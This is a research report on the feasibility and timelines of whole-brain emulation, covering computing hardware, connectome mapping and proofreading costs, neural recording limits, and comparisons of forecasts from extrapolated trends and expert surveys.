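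The price of computing has fallen more slowly than the largest machines have grown. Roadrunner delivered about 10 million FLOP/s per dollar in 2008. If El Capitan cost the $600 million typical of its class, it delivered about 2.9 billion FLOP/s per dollar in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. This implies that computing per dollar doubled every two years, close to the 1.9 years that Sandberg and Bostrom used for ordinary computers and much slower than their estimate of 1.1 years for supercomputers. If AI hardware follows a similar price trend, for the largest systems to grow 2.5 times a year, spending on them must rise by more than 75 percent every year, which can't continue for long.

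### Memory and the movement of data

A computer needs enough memory to hold a model brain before its speed matters. Zanichelli and colleagues put the memory needed for a simulated mouse brain at 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). This assumes that human neurons need as much memory as mouse neurons, so it may be somewhat too high, since the average human neuron probably has fewer synapses.

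LineShine has 13 petabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model of this size several times over. However, only 64 of each node's 576 gigabytes are high-bandwidth memory, which can deliver data fast enough to keep the processors reasonably busy. Across the machine this comes to 1.45 petabytes, about the lower end of the estimate. The rest of a larger model would sit in slower memory.

Speed is easier to compromise on than memory. A machine with a tenth of the required speed can still run the model, ten times slower than real time, but one with too little memory cannot hold the model unless it keeps swapping data to and from much slower storage.

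Even high-bandwidth memory is too slow for a spiking network to use the processors fully. According to Feng and colleagues, each LineShine node can perform about 120 trillion operations per second and read about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fast memory. It therefore has to perform 15 operations per byte to stay fully occupied. Delivering a spike to a synapse takes only about ten operations but requires reading the 10 to 20 bytes that describe the synapse. At best, that uses 3 to 7 percent of the processor's peak speed. Scattered data lower the figure further, because the processor often fetches a whole block of memory to use one number.

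This explains why CerebroSim used only about 1 percent of its nodes' peak speed. Multicompartment neurons require more arithmetic for each byte, but the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku still achieved an estimated 7.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1.5 percent of the peak of the nodes it used. Many scientific programs have the same problem. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that LineShine ranked first on HPCG, a test whose calculations resemble those of scientific software more closely than the TOP500 test's do. It reached 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, one hundredth of its TOP500 score.

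The gap between calculation and data movement is widening. Zanichelli and colleagues give long-term growth rates for three parts of a computer.

| Hardware | Growth every two years | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak calculation speed | 3 times | 1.3 years | 59,000 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 2.9 years | 110 times |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 4.1 years | 29 times |

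Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than calculation speed. El Capitan has about 540 times as much memory as Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004 (10 terabytes), but it calculates more than 42,000 times as fast. Forecasts based on FLOP/s alone therefore overstate how quickly computers are getting better at running brain models.

Communication between nodes sets a further limit. Each of CerebroSim's processes sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average. In a real-time run with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a process that contacted each of them separately at every step would have about five nanoseconds per message, but a single hop across LineShine's network takes about 1,070 nanoseconds. CerebroSim avoids this by bundling its messages and sending them early, which only works while there is enough calculation to do in the meantime.

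Adding nodes leaves each one with less calculation to do while messages travel between them, so communication is more likely to slow the run. When Feng and colleagues ran half a brain on 9,216 nodes, their program was 93 percent as efficient as it had been on 2,304. Doubling the nodes to 18,432 still made the run faster, but efficiency fell to 71 percent. Even with perfect scaling, Lu and colleagues would have needed more than 900,000 GPUs, 65 times as many as they had, to run their network in real time. A machine that divided the work so finely would probably spend most of its time passing messages.

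### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips, such as the Loihi 2 chips that ran the fly model, reduce data movement by keeping memory next to the processors. They are also event-driven, so silent parts of the network need little computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven operation lowers the computing needed to emulate a whole brain by several orders of magnitude, and it also reduces traffic between chips.

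The largest neuromorphic systems are still small compared with a human brain. IBM's TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Hala Point, an Intel system installed at Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 Hala Points would match the human neuron count, but matching the synapse count would take roughly 800 to 1,300, because each has room for only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with the human average of 1,200 to 2,000.

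These chips also suit some models better than others. An integrate-and-fire neuron needs updating only when an input arrives, because a simple formula gives its voltage after any period of silence. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron changes continuously, so the program has to keep updating it even when no spikes arrive. The savings also shrink if neurons fire often and have many connections, because the chips then spend much of their time managing events. In the five-compartment case, Zanichelli and colleagues kept the neurons clock-driven and made only the synapses event-driven, which still removed most of the work.

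Ordinary GPUs can also run event-driven programs, though few simulation packages support this yet. The particular advantage of neuromorphic hardware is that data travel a shorter distance, but its small memories, spread among the processors, take up far more chip area per byte than a conventional computer's main memory.

### Which levels of detail are within reach

The next table estimates how long LineShine would take to simulate one second of a human brain. It assumes that the program uses 1 percent of the machine's peak speed of 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is roughly the percentage CerebroSim used.

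| Level of detail | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Does it fit in 13 petabytes? | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neurons, event-driven synapses | 10^16 | yes | 0.4 seconds |
| Five-compartment neurons, event-driven synapses | 4 × 10^17 | probably | 16 seconds |
| Electrophysiology (roadmap) | 10^22 | barely | 4 days |
| Metabolites (roadmap) | 10^25 | no, it needs about 77 times as much | 12 years |
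| Single molecules (roadmap) | 10^43 | no | about 10^19 years |

The first two times are optimistic because they ignore the difficulty of passing messages quickly enough for real-time operation. Even if they are ten times too short, existing supercomputers are powerful enough for useful experiments with models of a few compartments per neuron. Large AI clusters could probably run such models faster if programmers adapted the software to them. Neither of the simpler models in the table includes long-term plasticity, which would require more operations per synapse and more memory.

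Hardware becomes a serious limit at the roadmap's electrophysiology level. LineShine has just enough memory to hold the model, but would take more than eight months to simulate one minute. Current machines are far too small for more detailed models. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that computers can simulate even a single neuron atom by atom for long enough to be useful. Simulations of single ion channels usually cover less than a few millionths of a second, while many channels take thousandths of a second or longer to open and close.

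Nobody knows which row of the table a faithful emulation requires. A later modelling paper from the Future of Humanity Institute treats the necessary level as a random variable, centred on the detailed side of electrophysiology with a spread of about one level. Going one level either way from electrophysiology changes the computing requirement from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. By comparison, the number of human synapses is uncertain by less than a factor of two.

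The level of detail an emulation needs is hard to determine because a detail can matter for one purpose and not for another. A model without separate branches might reproduce a neuron's average firing rate but get its response to two nearby inputs wrong. Whether that error affects behaviour depends on the rest of the circuit. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested testing this by building the most detailed possible model of a piece of tissue, simplifying it step by step, and noting when its behaviour changes. The test also requires recordings from the living tissue, because the detailed model could be wrong.

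Opinions about the main obstacle have changed since 2008. In their roadmap that year, Sandberg and Bostrom expected raw computing power, along with funding for large scanning facilities, to be the most likely limit on large emulations. In their 2025 summary, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is "not hardware or algorithms" but a lack of good experimental data.

The history of fruit fly simulation supports the later view. Sandberg and Bostrom judged in 2008 that modest clusters could already run compartment models of a fly's brain. Shiu and colleagues published their whole-brain model only in 2024, after the FlyWire connectome became available. Its neurons were much simpler than those the computers of 2008 could have simulated. For a human brain, the same conclusion holds only if a few compartments per neuron are enough. If an emulation needs thousands of compartments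 per neuron, or the chemistry inside them, both the data and the computers are inadequate.

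## What mapping and measuring a human brain would take

Even a simple emulation, with a few compartments per neuron, needs a map of the brain's wiring and recordings of its neurons' activity, and nobody has either for a human brain. Researchers obtain the wiring from dead tissue, but they can record the activity only while the brain is alive.

### From preserved tissue to a connectome

Mapping a brain at the level of synapses destroys it. Researchers fix the brain chemically, stain it with heavy metals, slice it and photograph every slice with an electron microscope, much as they did for the worm in 1986. Software now does most of the tracing. It aligns the images, identifies which patches belong to the same cell, and joins them into three-dimensional neurons. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

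The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide, so researchers usually aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and, allowing for downtime, record up to 200 million voxels per second. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of these microscopes could image a mouse brain in about four years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume they assume for a mouse brain, and they cite an estimate that imaging it within a decade would take 30,000 microscopes. At their price range of $0.5 million to $10 million each, the microscopes alone would cost $15 billion to $300 billion.

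Tracing is harder to speed up by buying equipment. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken at 20-nanometre intervals. If the software made an average of one error per 100,000 images, about 39 percent of such axons would contain at least one error. Some errors split a neuron into pieces, and others merge two neurons into one. Missing or damaged sections cause many of these errors.

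*Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 report from the British research charity Wellcome, estimates that manually proofreading a map of a whole mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years. Imaging the brain would take roughly 100 microscope-years, so proofreading is by far the slowest step.

### Storing the images

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains

1.2 × 10²⁴ nm³ / (10 nm)³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

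At two bytes per voxel, the images would fill 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes), or about 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. Voxels 25 nanometres across would reduce this about 16-fold but make the thinnest axons harder to follow. Google Research, whose connectomics team maps mouse and human tissue, says existing technology cannot gather and analyse a zettabyte of data.

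Zanichelli and colleagues describe a method that compresses electron microscope images 128-fold without making neurons harder to trace later. That would reduce 2.4 zettabytes (2,400 exabytes) to about 19 exabytes, and large commercial data centres can already hold several exabytes. To finish imaging in a year, the microscopes would have to send out about 600 terabits per second without compression, or 5 with it. Both rates are well below the 13,000 terabits per second that Google has reported for the network inside one of its data centres.

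However, the compression test only checked whether software could still trace neurons. An emulation may depend on smaller details, such as the vesicles that hold a synapse's transmitter, and nobody knows which of these are safe to discard. The first maps may therefore need much more storage than the compressed figure.

### What a map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, or $5 million in total. They estimate roughly $100 per neuron for recent larval zebrafish projects, though proofreading of those maps is unfinished. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion.

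Cost per neuron is also a poor basis for comparing species, because mammalian neurons are larger and have more branches. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, which describes the male fly's nervous system, reports that proofreading took experts an estimated 44 person-years. That is around half an hour for each of the fly's roughly 166,000 neurons. A single large neuron in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours, even if the proofreader follows only its local branches.

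Published estimates of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain differ widely. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), cites Wellcome's estimates of $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites Wellcome's projection of $10 billion over about 15 years. Zanichelli and colleagues write that proofreading could cost "upwards of $1 billion", citing a 2023 report by Jefferis and colleagues.

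That is probably the same Wellcome report. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite it for the claim that proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of project costs. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping methods, gives the same percentage alongside Wellcome's estimates. At the lower figure of $1 billion, proofreading would account for at most 83 percent of project costs, so that figure does not fit the rest of the estimate.

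Different assumptions about wages could explain the gap. At 2,000 hours a year and the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, 100,000 person-years would cost $2 billion. Wellcome's range works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, which is closer to the full cost of employing skilled staff in a rich country. Both estimates imply less than three hours of work per neuron on average. This is plausible because about 52 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are small. A project that mapped only the cortex would need far more time per neuron.

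### Automating the proofreading

In May 2025 Google researchers released PATHFINDER, a system that automates much of the joining of neuron fragments. It proposes many ways to assemble the fragments, then uses a neural network to score how much each assembled shape looks like a real neuron, based on features such as branching and curvature. The network was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. The developers report that PATHFINDER raises proofreading throughput by up to 84 times.

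Dividing Wellcome's estimate by 84 leaves about 1,200 person-years of work for a mouse brain, costing $80 million to $250 million. Schons gives the system's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres per hour. If he means an hour of human work, a mouse brain would take about 3,300 person-years. Either workload would be feasible for a large institute. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so at the same effort per neuron it would take around 1.5 million person-years, even with the full 84-fold gain.

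The 84-fold figure comes from a preprint that tested PATHFINDER on high-quality images of one piece of mouse cortex. The developers compared the result with earlier estimates of what a whole mouse brain would require, not with a team proofreading the same tissue by older methods. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the gain still needs confirmation on other data sets and microscope types. A whole brain will also include regions with different cells, as well as more damaged sections than a carefully chosen block.

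Other results also suggest that software can take over much of this work, though with smaller gains. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a system on corrections people had made to the male fly's connectome. They found that it could provide 90 percent of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80 percent lower cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this raised the share of connections completed by only 1.3 percentage points.

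Proofreading was still the rate-limiting step in mid-2026, according to *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026). The team released more than 716,000 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue so that developers can train and compare proofreading systems. In *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) try to save labour by estimating when further corrections no longer change the overall network. This is useful for studying general patterns of wiring, but an emulation of one individual may depend on connections that barely affect measures of the overall network.

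### Expanding the tissue and labelling the cells

A competing approach replaces the electron microscope with an ordinary light microscope, which normally cannot separate objects less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy, the swelling-gel method already tried on worms, gets around this limit by enlarging the sample. Enlarging it 16 times brings the effective resolution to about 20 nanometres sideways, but only about 50 in depth.

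In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this method, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons densely in a piece of mouse cortex. They imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need more than 300 years for a mouse brain and nearly 900,000 years for a human one. But they used a standard microscope, and faster optics could greatly shorten these times. The method also lets researchers label particular proteins, including those that distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses. Electron microscope images contain little of this information, so the fly modellers had to rely on software predictions that were sometimes wrong.

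E11 Bio's version, PRISM, is meant to make proofreading much easier. Viruses carry genes for 18 different proteins into the neurons of a living animal, and each neuron makes its own random combination, which acts as a barcode. After the animal dies, researchers expand the tissue and stain it repeatedly to read the barcodes. If a section is missing, they can still match the two ends of a broken axon. In about ten million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with barcodes than with a single-colour label.

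If each protein is simply present or absent, 18 of them give 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, barcodes. In a mouse, an average of about 270 neurons would share each barcode. Shared barcodes are tolerable if the cells lie far apart. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, about 10 million human neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

Getting the genes into the cells is a more serious problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Neurons also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and the barcodes cannot help map a brain that is already preserved.

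Schons, who led the 2025 survey and so is not an independent source, believes that expansion, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions". Even the higher figure assumes that software will do nearly all the proofreading, and no one has yet combined these methods at that scale. Multiplying his mouse figure by 1,000, he estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome and tens of billions for each one after it. His optimistic budget for the first complete human emulation is also tens of billions, which would require mapping to cost far less than the $100 billion he extrapolates.

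### How much mammalian brain is mapped

The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, but proofreading of the map is far from finished. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that proofreaders had made 1,046,656 corrections by September 2024. They concentrated on the cells that particular studies needed, so some neurons are much more complete than others. By January 2025 they had cleaned about 1,700 axons in a block with about 120,000 neurons. Schons wrote in 2026 that the work was still going on.

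The next projects aim for about ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began funding them in 2023 through a $150 million programme. One, led by Harvard with $33 million, targets the hippocampus. Changes in NIH priorities apparently disrupted its funding in early 2025, although the technical work seemed to be continuing. Another, led by the Allen Institute, is developing methods for a whole mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would take 40 to 50 of its microscopes five years. UK Research and Innovation's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a programme that starts with the first vertebrate connectomes and moves on to the mouse.

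The largest map of human brain tissue at this resolution covers about 1.05 cubic millimetres of temporal cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the map in 2024. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in 1.4 petabytes of images. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells.

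Zanichelli and colleagues give this block as 0.00007 percent of the brain in one place and 0.000001 percent in another. For a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, the calculation is

1.05 / 1,200,000 ≈ 0.0000009, or 0.00009 percent

Their first figure is close to this and would be right for a somewhat larger brain. The second is about 90 times too small, perhaps because someone rounded the fraction and added a percent sign without multiplying by 100. The 104 proofread cells make up about one 800-millionth of the brain's neurons.

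Coarser maps of a whole human brain may come much sooner. SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific collaboration, plans to image a human brain with X-rays at a resolution of 300 nanometres and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre per minute. Images at that resolution can show where cells lie and where long fibres run, but not individual synapses.

### Why activity is harder to record than wiring

Researchers can divide preserved tissue among thousands of microscopes and spend years imaging it, but they have to measure activity in an intact, living brain, where it changes within milliseconds.

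The largest recordings of individual neurons in a mammal cover about a million cells on the upper surface of a mouse's brain, or about 1.4 percent of its neurons. At two images per second, they produce two million measurements per second. Schons assumes that a good recording would sample each neuron 200 times per second, which comes to 14 billion measurements per second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. That is about 7,000 times the current rate for the mouse and nearly 9 million times for the human.

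Light microscopes cannot reach the remaining cells because brain tissue scatters light. Ordinary fluorescence microscopes reach 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into the brain. Two-photon microscopes, which excite the fluorescent marker with two low-energy infrared photons instead of one higher-energy photon, reach 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres. Three-photon microscopes reach about 1.3 millimetres but heat the tissue more. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high. Two- and three-photon microscopes also scan point by point, so recording more neurons leaves less time for each and makes the signal noisier. A stronger laser would compensate, but too much light damages the cells.

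Calcium imaging also requires genetically modifying the neurons and putting a window in the skull, which rules it out for humans at present. The alternative is to record with electrodes. During brain operations on eight people, a single fine probe recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Even if each implant could record 1,000 neurons, covering a human brain would take 86 million implants, which would destroy much of the tissue they were meant to measure.

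Some researchers hope to use "neural dust", proposed implants 50 to 100 micrometres across that ultrasound would both power and read. One 50-micrometre cube for every neuron in a human brain would take up about nine times the brain's volume. Zanichelli and colleagues describe complete human recordings at single-neuron resolution as "permanently out of reach". No existing method offers a way to make them, though no one can rule out that an unknown method could.

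### Inferring activity from structure

The proposed remedy is to study animals small enough to measure completely and learn from them how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour. Researchers would collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same animal, as in Boyden and Körding's plan for the worm. They would train a model on these data to predict a neuron's responses from its shape, synapses and molecules. They could then apply the model to a mapped mouse or human brain whose activity nobody had recorded.

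One such data set is nearly complete. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish for two hours, at roughly one image per second, while the fish responded to moving patterns and flashes of light. The team then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope. Schons expected the fish's connectome in 2026 and put the cost of the work since 2019 at more than $10 million. He estimated that a full programme for animals with fewer than a million neurons would cost about $100 million.

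The results from the worm and the fly's visual system suggest that wiring alone will not be enough. Detailed protein maps should help, and Zanichelli and colleagues report methods that can label about 20 kinds of protein in one sample. It is unknown how many kinds a model would need, and Schons acknowledges that it might be hundreds.

The weakest point is the step from small animals to humans. A rule that works for zebrafish may fail for human neurons, which differ in size, shape and molecular make-up. Researchers could not check it against a full human recording, but they can make partial checks. The MICrONS team recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse before mapping the same tissue, so researchers could first test a rule learned in fish on a mammal. They can also keep slices of surgically removed human brain tissue alive long enough to measure single cells with patch-clamp electrodes.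 Even if the predictions held for those cells, small errors could still add up across the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

Average values for each cell type would not be enough to model a particular person with their memories. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, without reproducing any one person's memories or personality.

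## What extrapolations and forecasts say about dates

The gap between the worm and the human brain is 28.1 doublings. Multiplying that by the time each doubling takes gives a number of years, which the table counts from 2026. The last column instead uses 34.5 doublings, the middle of the range for synapses.

| Doubling time | Trend it roughly matches | From neuron counts | From synapse counts |
|---|---|---|---|
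| 9 months | leading AI supercomputers since 2019 | 21 years (2047) | 26 years (2052) |
| 18 months | Moore's law as people often quote it | 42 years (2068) | 52 years (2078) |
| 2 years | computing per dollar | 56 years (2082) | 69 years (2095) |

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the popular version, computing power doubles every 18 months.

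### What the calculation assumes

In 2008 the magazine SEED reported that Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project expected to model a complete human brain on a single machine within ten years if computing speeds kept growing exponentially. The argument in a 2010 Scientific American article is more cautious and includes no date. According to the article, if Moore's law lasts, computers should eventually be powerful enough for devices that work on the brain's principles, and by then knowledge of the brain "should be complete enough". There is no well-documented doubling time for knowledge of the brain, as there is for computing power.

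Both versions start from what computers can do. Computers could run a simple model of the worm by about 1986, so the count of doublings should begin there. Starting it in 2026 assumes that 302 neurons are the most a computer can run today. From 1986, the count reaches the human brain in 2028 at 18 months per doubling. At the 13 months that Sandberg and Bostrom found for supercomputers, it would have reached the human brain in 2016.

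Machines have since run networks with about as many neurons as the human brain. Izhikevich ran 100 billion model neurons in 2005, though extremely slowly, and Feng and colleagues ran 86 billion in 2026. Neither network was an emulation. With the correct starting point, the extrapolation gives a reasonable date for the hardware, but it doesn't predict when an emulation will exist.

Growth in computing still matters if an emulation needs more detail than point neurons provide. The calculation should then start from what current machines can deliver. LineShine, running at 1 percent of its peak, supplies about 2.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The electrophysiology level in the 2008 roadmap needs 10^22:

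log₂(10^22 / (2.7 × 10^16)) ≈ 18.5 doublings

That takes 14 years at nine months per doubling and 37 years at two years per doubling, which gives dates of 2040 and 2063. The metabolite level needs 28.5 doublings, which is coincidentally almost the same as the gap in neuron count between worm and human. Extrapolating from the worm's neuron count therefore gives roughly the date for a real-time simulation of the brain's chemistry.

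These dates are for simulations that run in real time. A simulation that ran 1,000 times slower would need ten fewer doublings and could start 7 to 20 years earlier.

### Extrapolating the map

The number of neurons in the largest complete connectome rose from 302 in 1986 to 139,255 in 2024. That is 8.8 doublings in 38 years, or one every 4.3 years. From the fly to a human takes another 19.2:

log₂(86,000,000,000 / 139,255) × 4.3 years ≈ 83 years

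The human connectome would then arrive around 2107, and the mouse's around 2062.

This is a very weak forecast. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how large the error might be. One new point could move the date by decades. According to Schons, a US programme aims to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033. If someone finished the diagram that year, the doubling time since 1986 would fall to 2.6 years and the human date would move to 2060. A line through only the fly in 2024 and the mouse in 2033 would give a doubling time of one year and a human date of 2043.

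The forecast also depends on whether the gap is measured in neurons or in volume. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short version of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the human brain at 30 million times the volume of the fly's. That is nearly 25 doublings, compared with 19 for neurons. Microscopes have to image volume, so the neuron count probably understates the remaining work. If mapped volume also doubled every 4.3 years, the extra doublings would add about 24 years.

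The trend in costs is similar. The estimated cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. That is 7.4 halvings in about 39 years, or one every 5.3 years. The date when a human map becomes affordable depends on how much someone is willing to pay.

| Budget for a human connectome | Cost per neuron | Halvings from $100 | Date on this trend |
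|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | about 1 cent | 13.1 | 2094 |
| $10 billion | about 12 cents | 9.7 | 2077 |
| $100 billion | about $1.16 | 6.4 | 2059 |

The starting price of $100 per neuron is probably too low for a mammal. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Starting from $1,000 would require 3.3 more halvings of the price, which would make every date in the table about 18 years later.

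Automation could remove decades in a single step. If proofreading were the only cost, the 84-fold gain reported for PATHFINDER would equal 6.4 halvings, or 34 years of the trend. But the other costs remain. If proofreading accounts for 95 percent of the total, the overall saving is

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/84) ≈ 16 times

That is four halvings, or about 21 years. After such a gain, imaging and tissue preparation would account for most of the cost, and further improvements in tracing software would save little.

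### Extrapolating recordings of activity

In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Körding estimated that the number of neurons researchers could record simultaneously doubled every 7.4 years. In *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021), Urai, Doiron and colleagues found that the trend had held for electrodes and that the number of neurons recorded with calcium imaging had grown faster. They extrapolated that recording every neuron in a mouse brain might become possible in between two decades and a century.

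If electrodes now record about 5,000 neurons at once, recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take 13.8 more doublings, or 102 years, which matches the long end of that range. Imaging has already reached about a million neurons in a mouse, so it would take only about six more doublings. Urai and colleagues note that imaging records more neurons with some loss of speed, depth or signal quality.

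Other estimates use data per second, which is the number of neurons multiplied by how often each is sampled. Recording a whole human brain at 200 samples per neuron per second would take about 23 doublings of today's highest rate.

| Trend | Growth | Doubling time | Time to reach a human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, from one million | Stevenson and Körding's rate | 7.4 years | 121 years |
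| Measurements per second (Schons) | 1,000 times in 40 years | 4.0 years | 92 years |
| Effective data rate since 2008 (Zanichelli and colleagues) | about 100 times in 17 years | 2.6 years | 59 years |

The fastest of these trends does not reach the human brain until the 2080s, and all three may fail long before then. A doubling time based on recordings near the surface of a mouse's brain does not show when scattered light and damaged tissue will stop progress. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a limited part of larger brains for the foreseeable future. Anyone who forecasts a human emulation this century is therefore probably assuming that modellers can infer most of the brain's activity from its structure.

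### Two forecasts that combine several trends

Since an emulation needs several things at once, its date depends on whichever comes last. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, built a model on this idea:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, drawing the uncertain quantities at random in each. For hardware, he drew the level of detail required, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for the price of computing. He assumed that serious work on scanning would begin within 30 years and then take about a decade, give or take a decade. He used a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years, for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model.

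He ran the model with two historical data sets on the growth of computing.

| Result | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
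| Scenarios in which hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% |

The medians leave out the scenarios in which emulation never arrives. When those are included, the chance of emulation is about 40 percent by 2064 with the first data set and about 25 percent by 2059 with the second. These figures are still optimistic, because they assume that a scan can be turned into a working model.

When Sandberg swaps one record of computing prices for another, the main bottleneck in his model changes from hardware to neuroscience, though nothing about the brain differs between the two runs. The model therefore can't show which of them is the real limit. Sandberg warns that the model's percentages depend heavily on his assumptions, and he describes the exercise as largely a way of combining his own guesses.

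The model is more useful for showing how progress would differ depending on whether hardware or neuroscience is the last obstacle. If it is hardware, working emulations of small animals will appear years before a human one, because small brains need less computing. If it is neuroscience, the field may seem stuck for a long time and then advance suddenly, with enough cheap computing already available to run many copies. So far the worm and the fly fit the second case, since computers can easily run models of both but no one has emulated either.

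Jun Igarashi, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, took part in both the human-scale cerebellum run and the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), he extrapolates four trends: supercomputer performance, cell-type classification, connectomics, and large-scale recording of neural activity. He estimates that a cellular-level simulation of the whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034, and one of the marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. He expects a human brain simulation later but gives no year.

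Igarashi allows ten years to get from simulating a mouse brain to simulating a marmoset brain, which has some 600 million neurons, about three doublings more. The human brain is another seven doublings away, so at the same pace a simulation of it would arrive in about 2067. These dates are for cellular-level simulations. An emulation would also have to match the animal's behaviour for the right reasons, so it could come much later.

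### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2009, a year after the SEED article, Markram said of building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years", according to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours*. The goals of his Blue Brain Project later became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, launched in 2013. By the end of the ten years, in 2019, there was no human brain simulation of the kind he had promised. Schons's introductory guide lists Blue Brain among the examples that sceptics of brain emulation cite.

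The inventor Ray Kurzweil has a similar record. A reader of the 2011 forum post *Whole Brain Emulation* cited his date for brain emulation as 2025, and thought it might be a bit too optimistic but not by much. In the same discussion, David Dalrymple called himself "a disciple of Kurzweil" and admitted that he tended to predict breakthroughs too early. Dalrymple's dates for the worm also passed without success.

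Jeff Kaufman, the best-known pessimist in that discussion, estimated about 350 years, which points to around 2361, so nobody can check his estimate soon. But one of his inputs was that simulating the worm would take perhaps ten more years. That period ended in 2021, so he was too optimistic even about the step he could judge best.

Forecasts about hardware have a mixed record. Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer date for spiking neurons was nearly right, while Izhikevich's 2016 date for a human-sized model in real time was far too early. The errors in forecasts of emulation itself cannot be measured yet, because emulation has not happened.

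### Current forecasts

Schons gives the most detailed recent timetable. He thinks a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a larval zebrafish or a fruit fly, could arrive in three to eight years, or 2029 to 2034 counting from 2026. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

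He calls these budgets and dates optimistic. He says costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put the human date between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The upper end is close to the date from the cost trend with a $1 billion budget. He based the forecast on dozens of conversations with experts and on guesses from technological trends, not on a formal model.

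In May 2026, the Allen Institute published similar estimates of three to eight years for the zebrafish and the fruit fly, and "likely a few decades" for a human. Its article describes the survey that Schons led and that the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote, so the two forecasts count as roughly one opinion. According to the article, even far more computing power could leave gaps that researchers would have to fill by inferring what neurons do from their connections and molecules.

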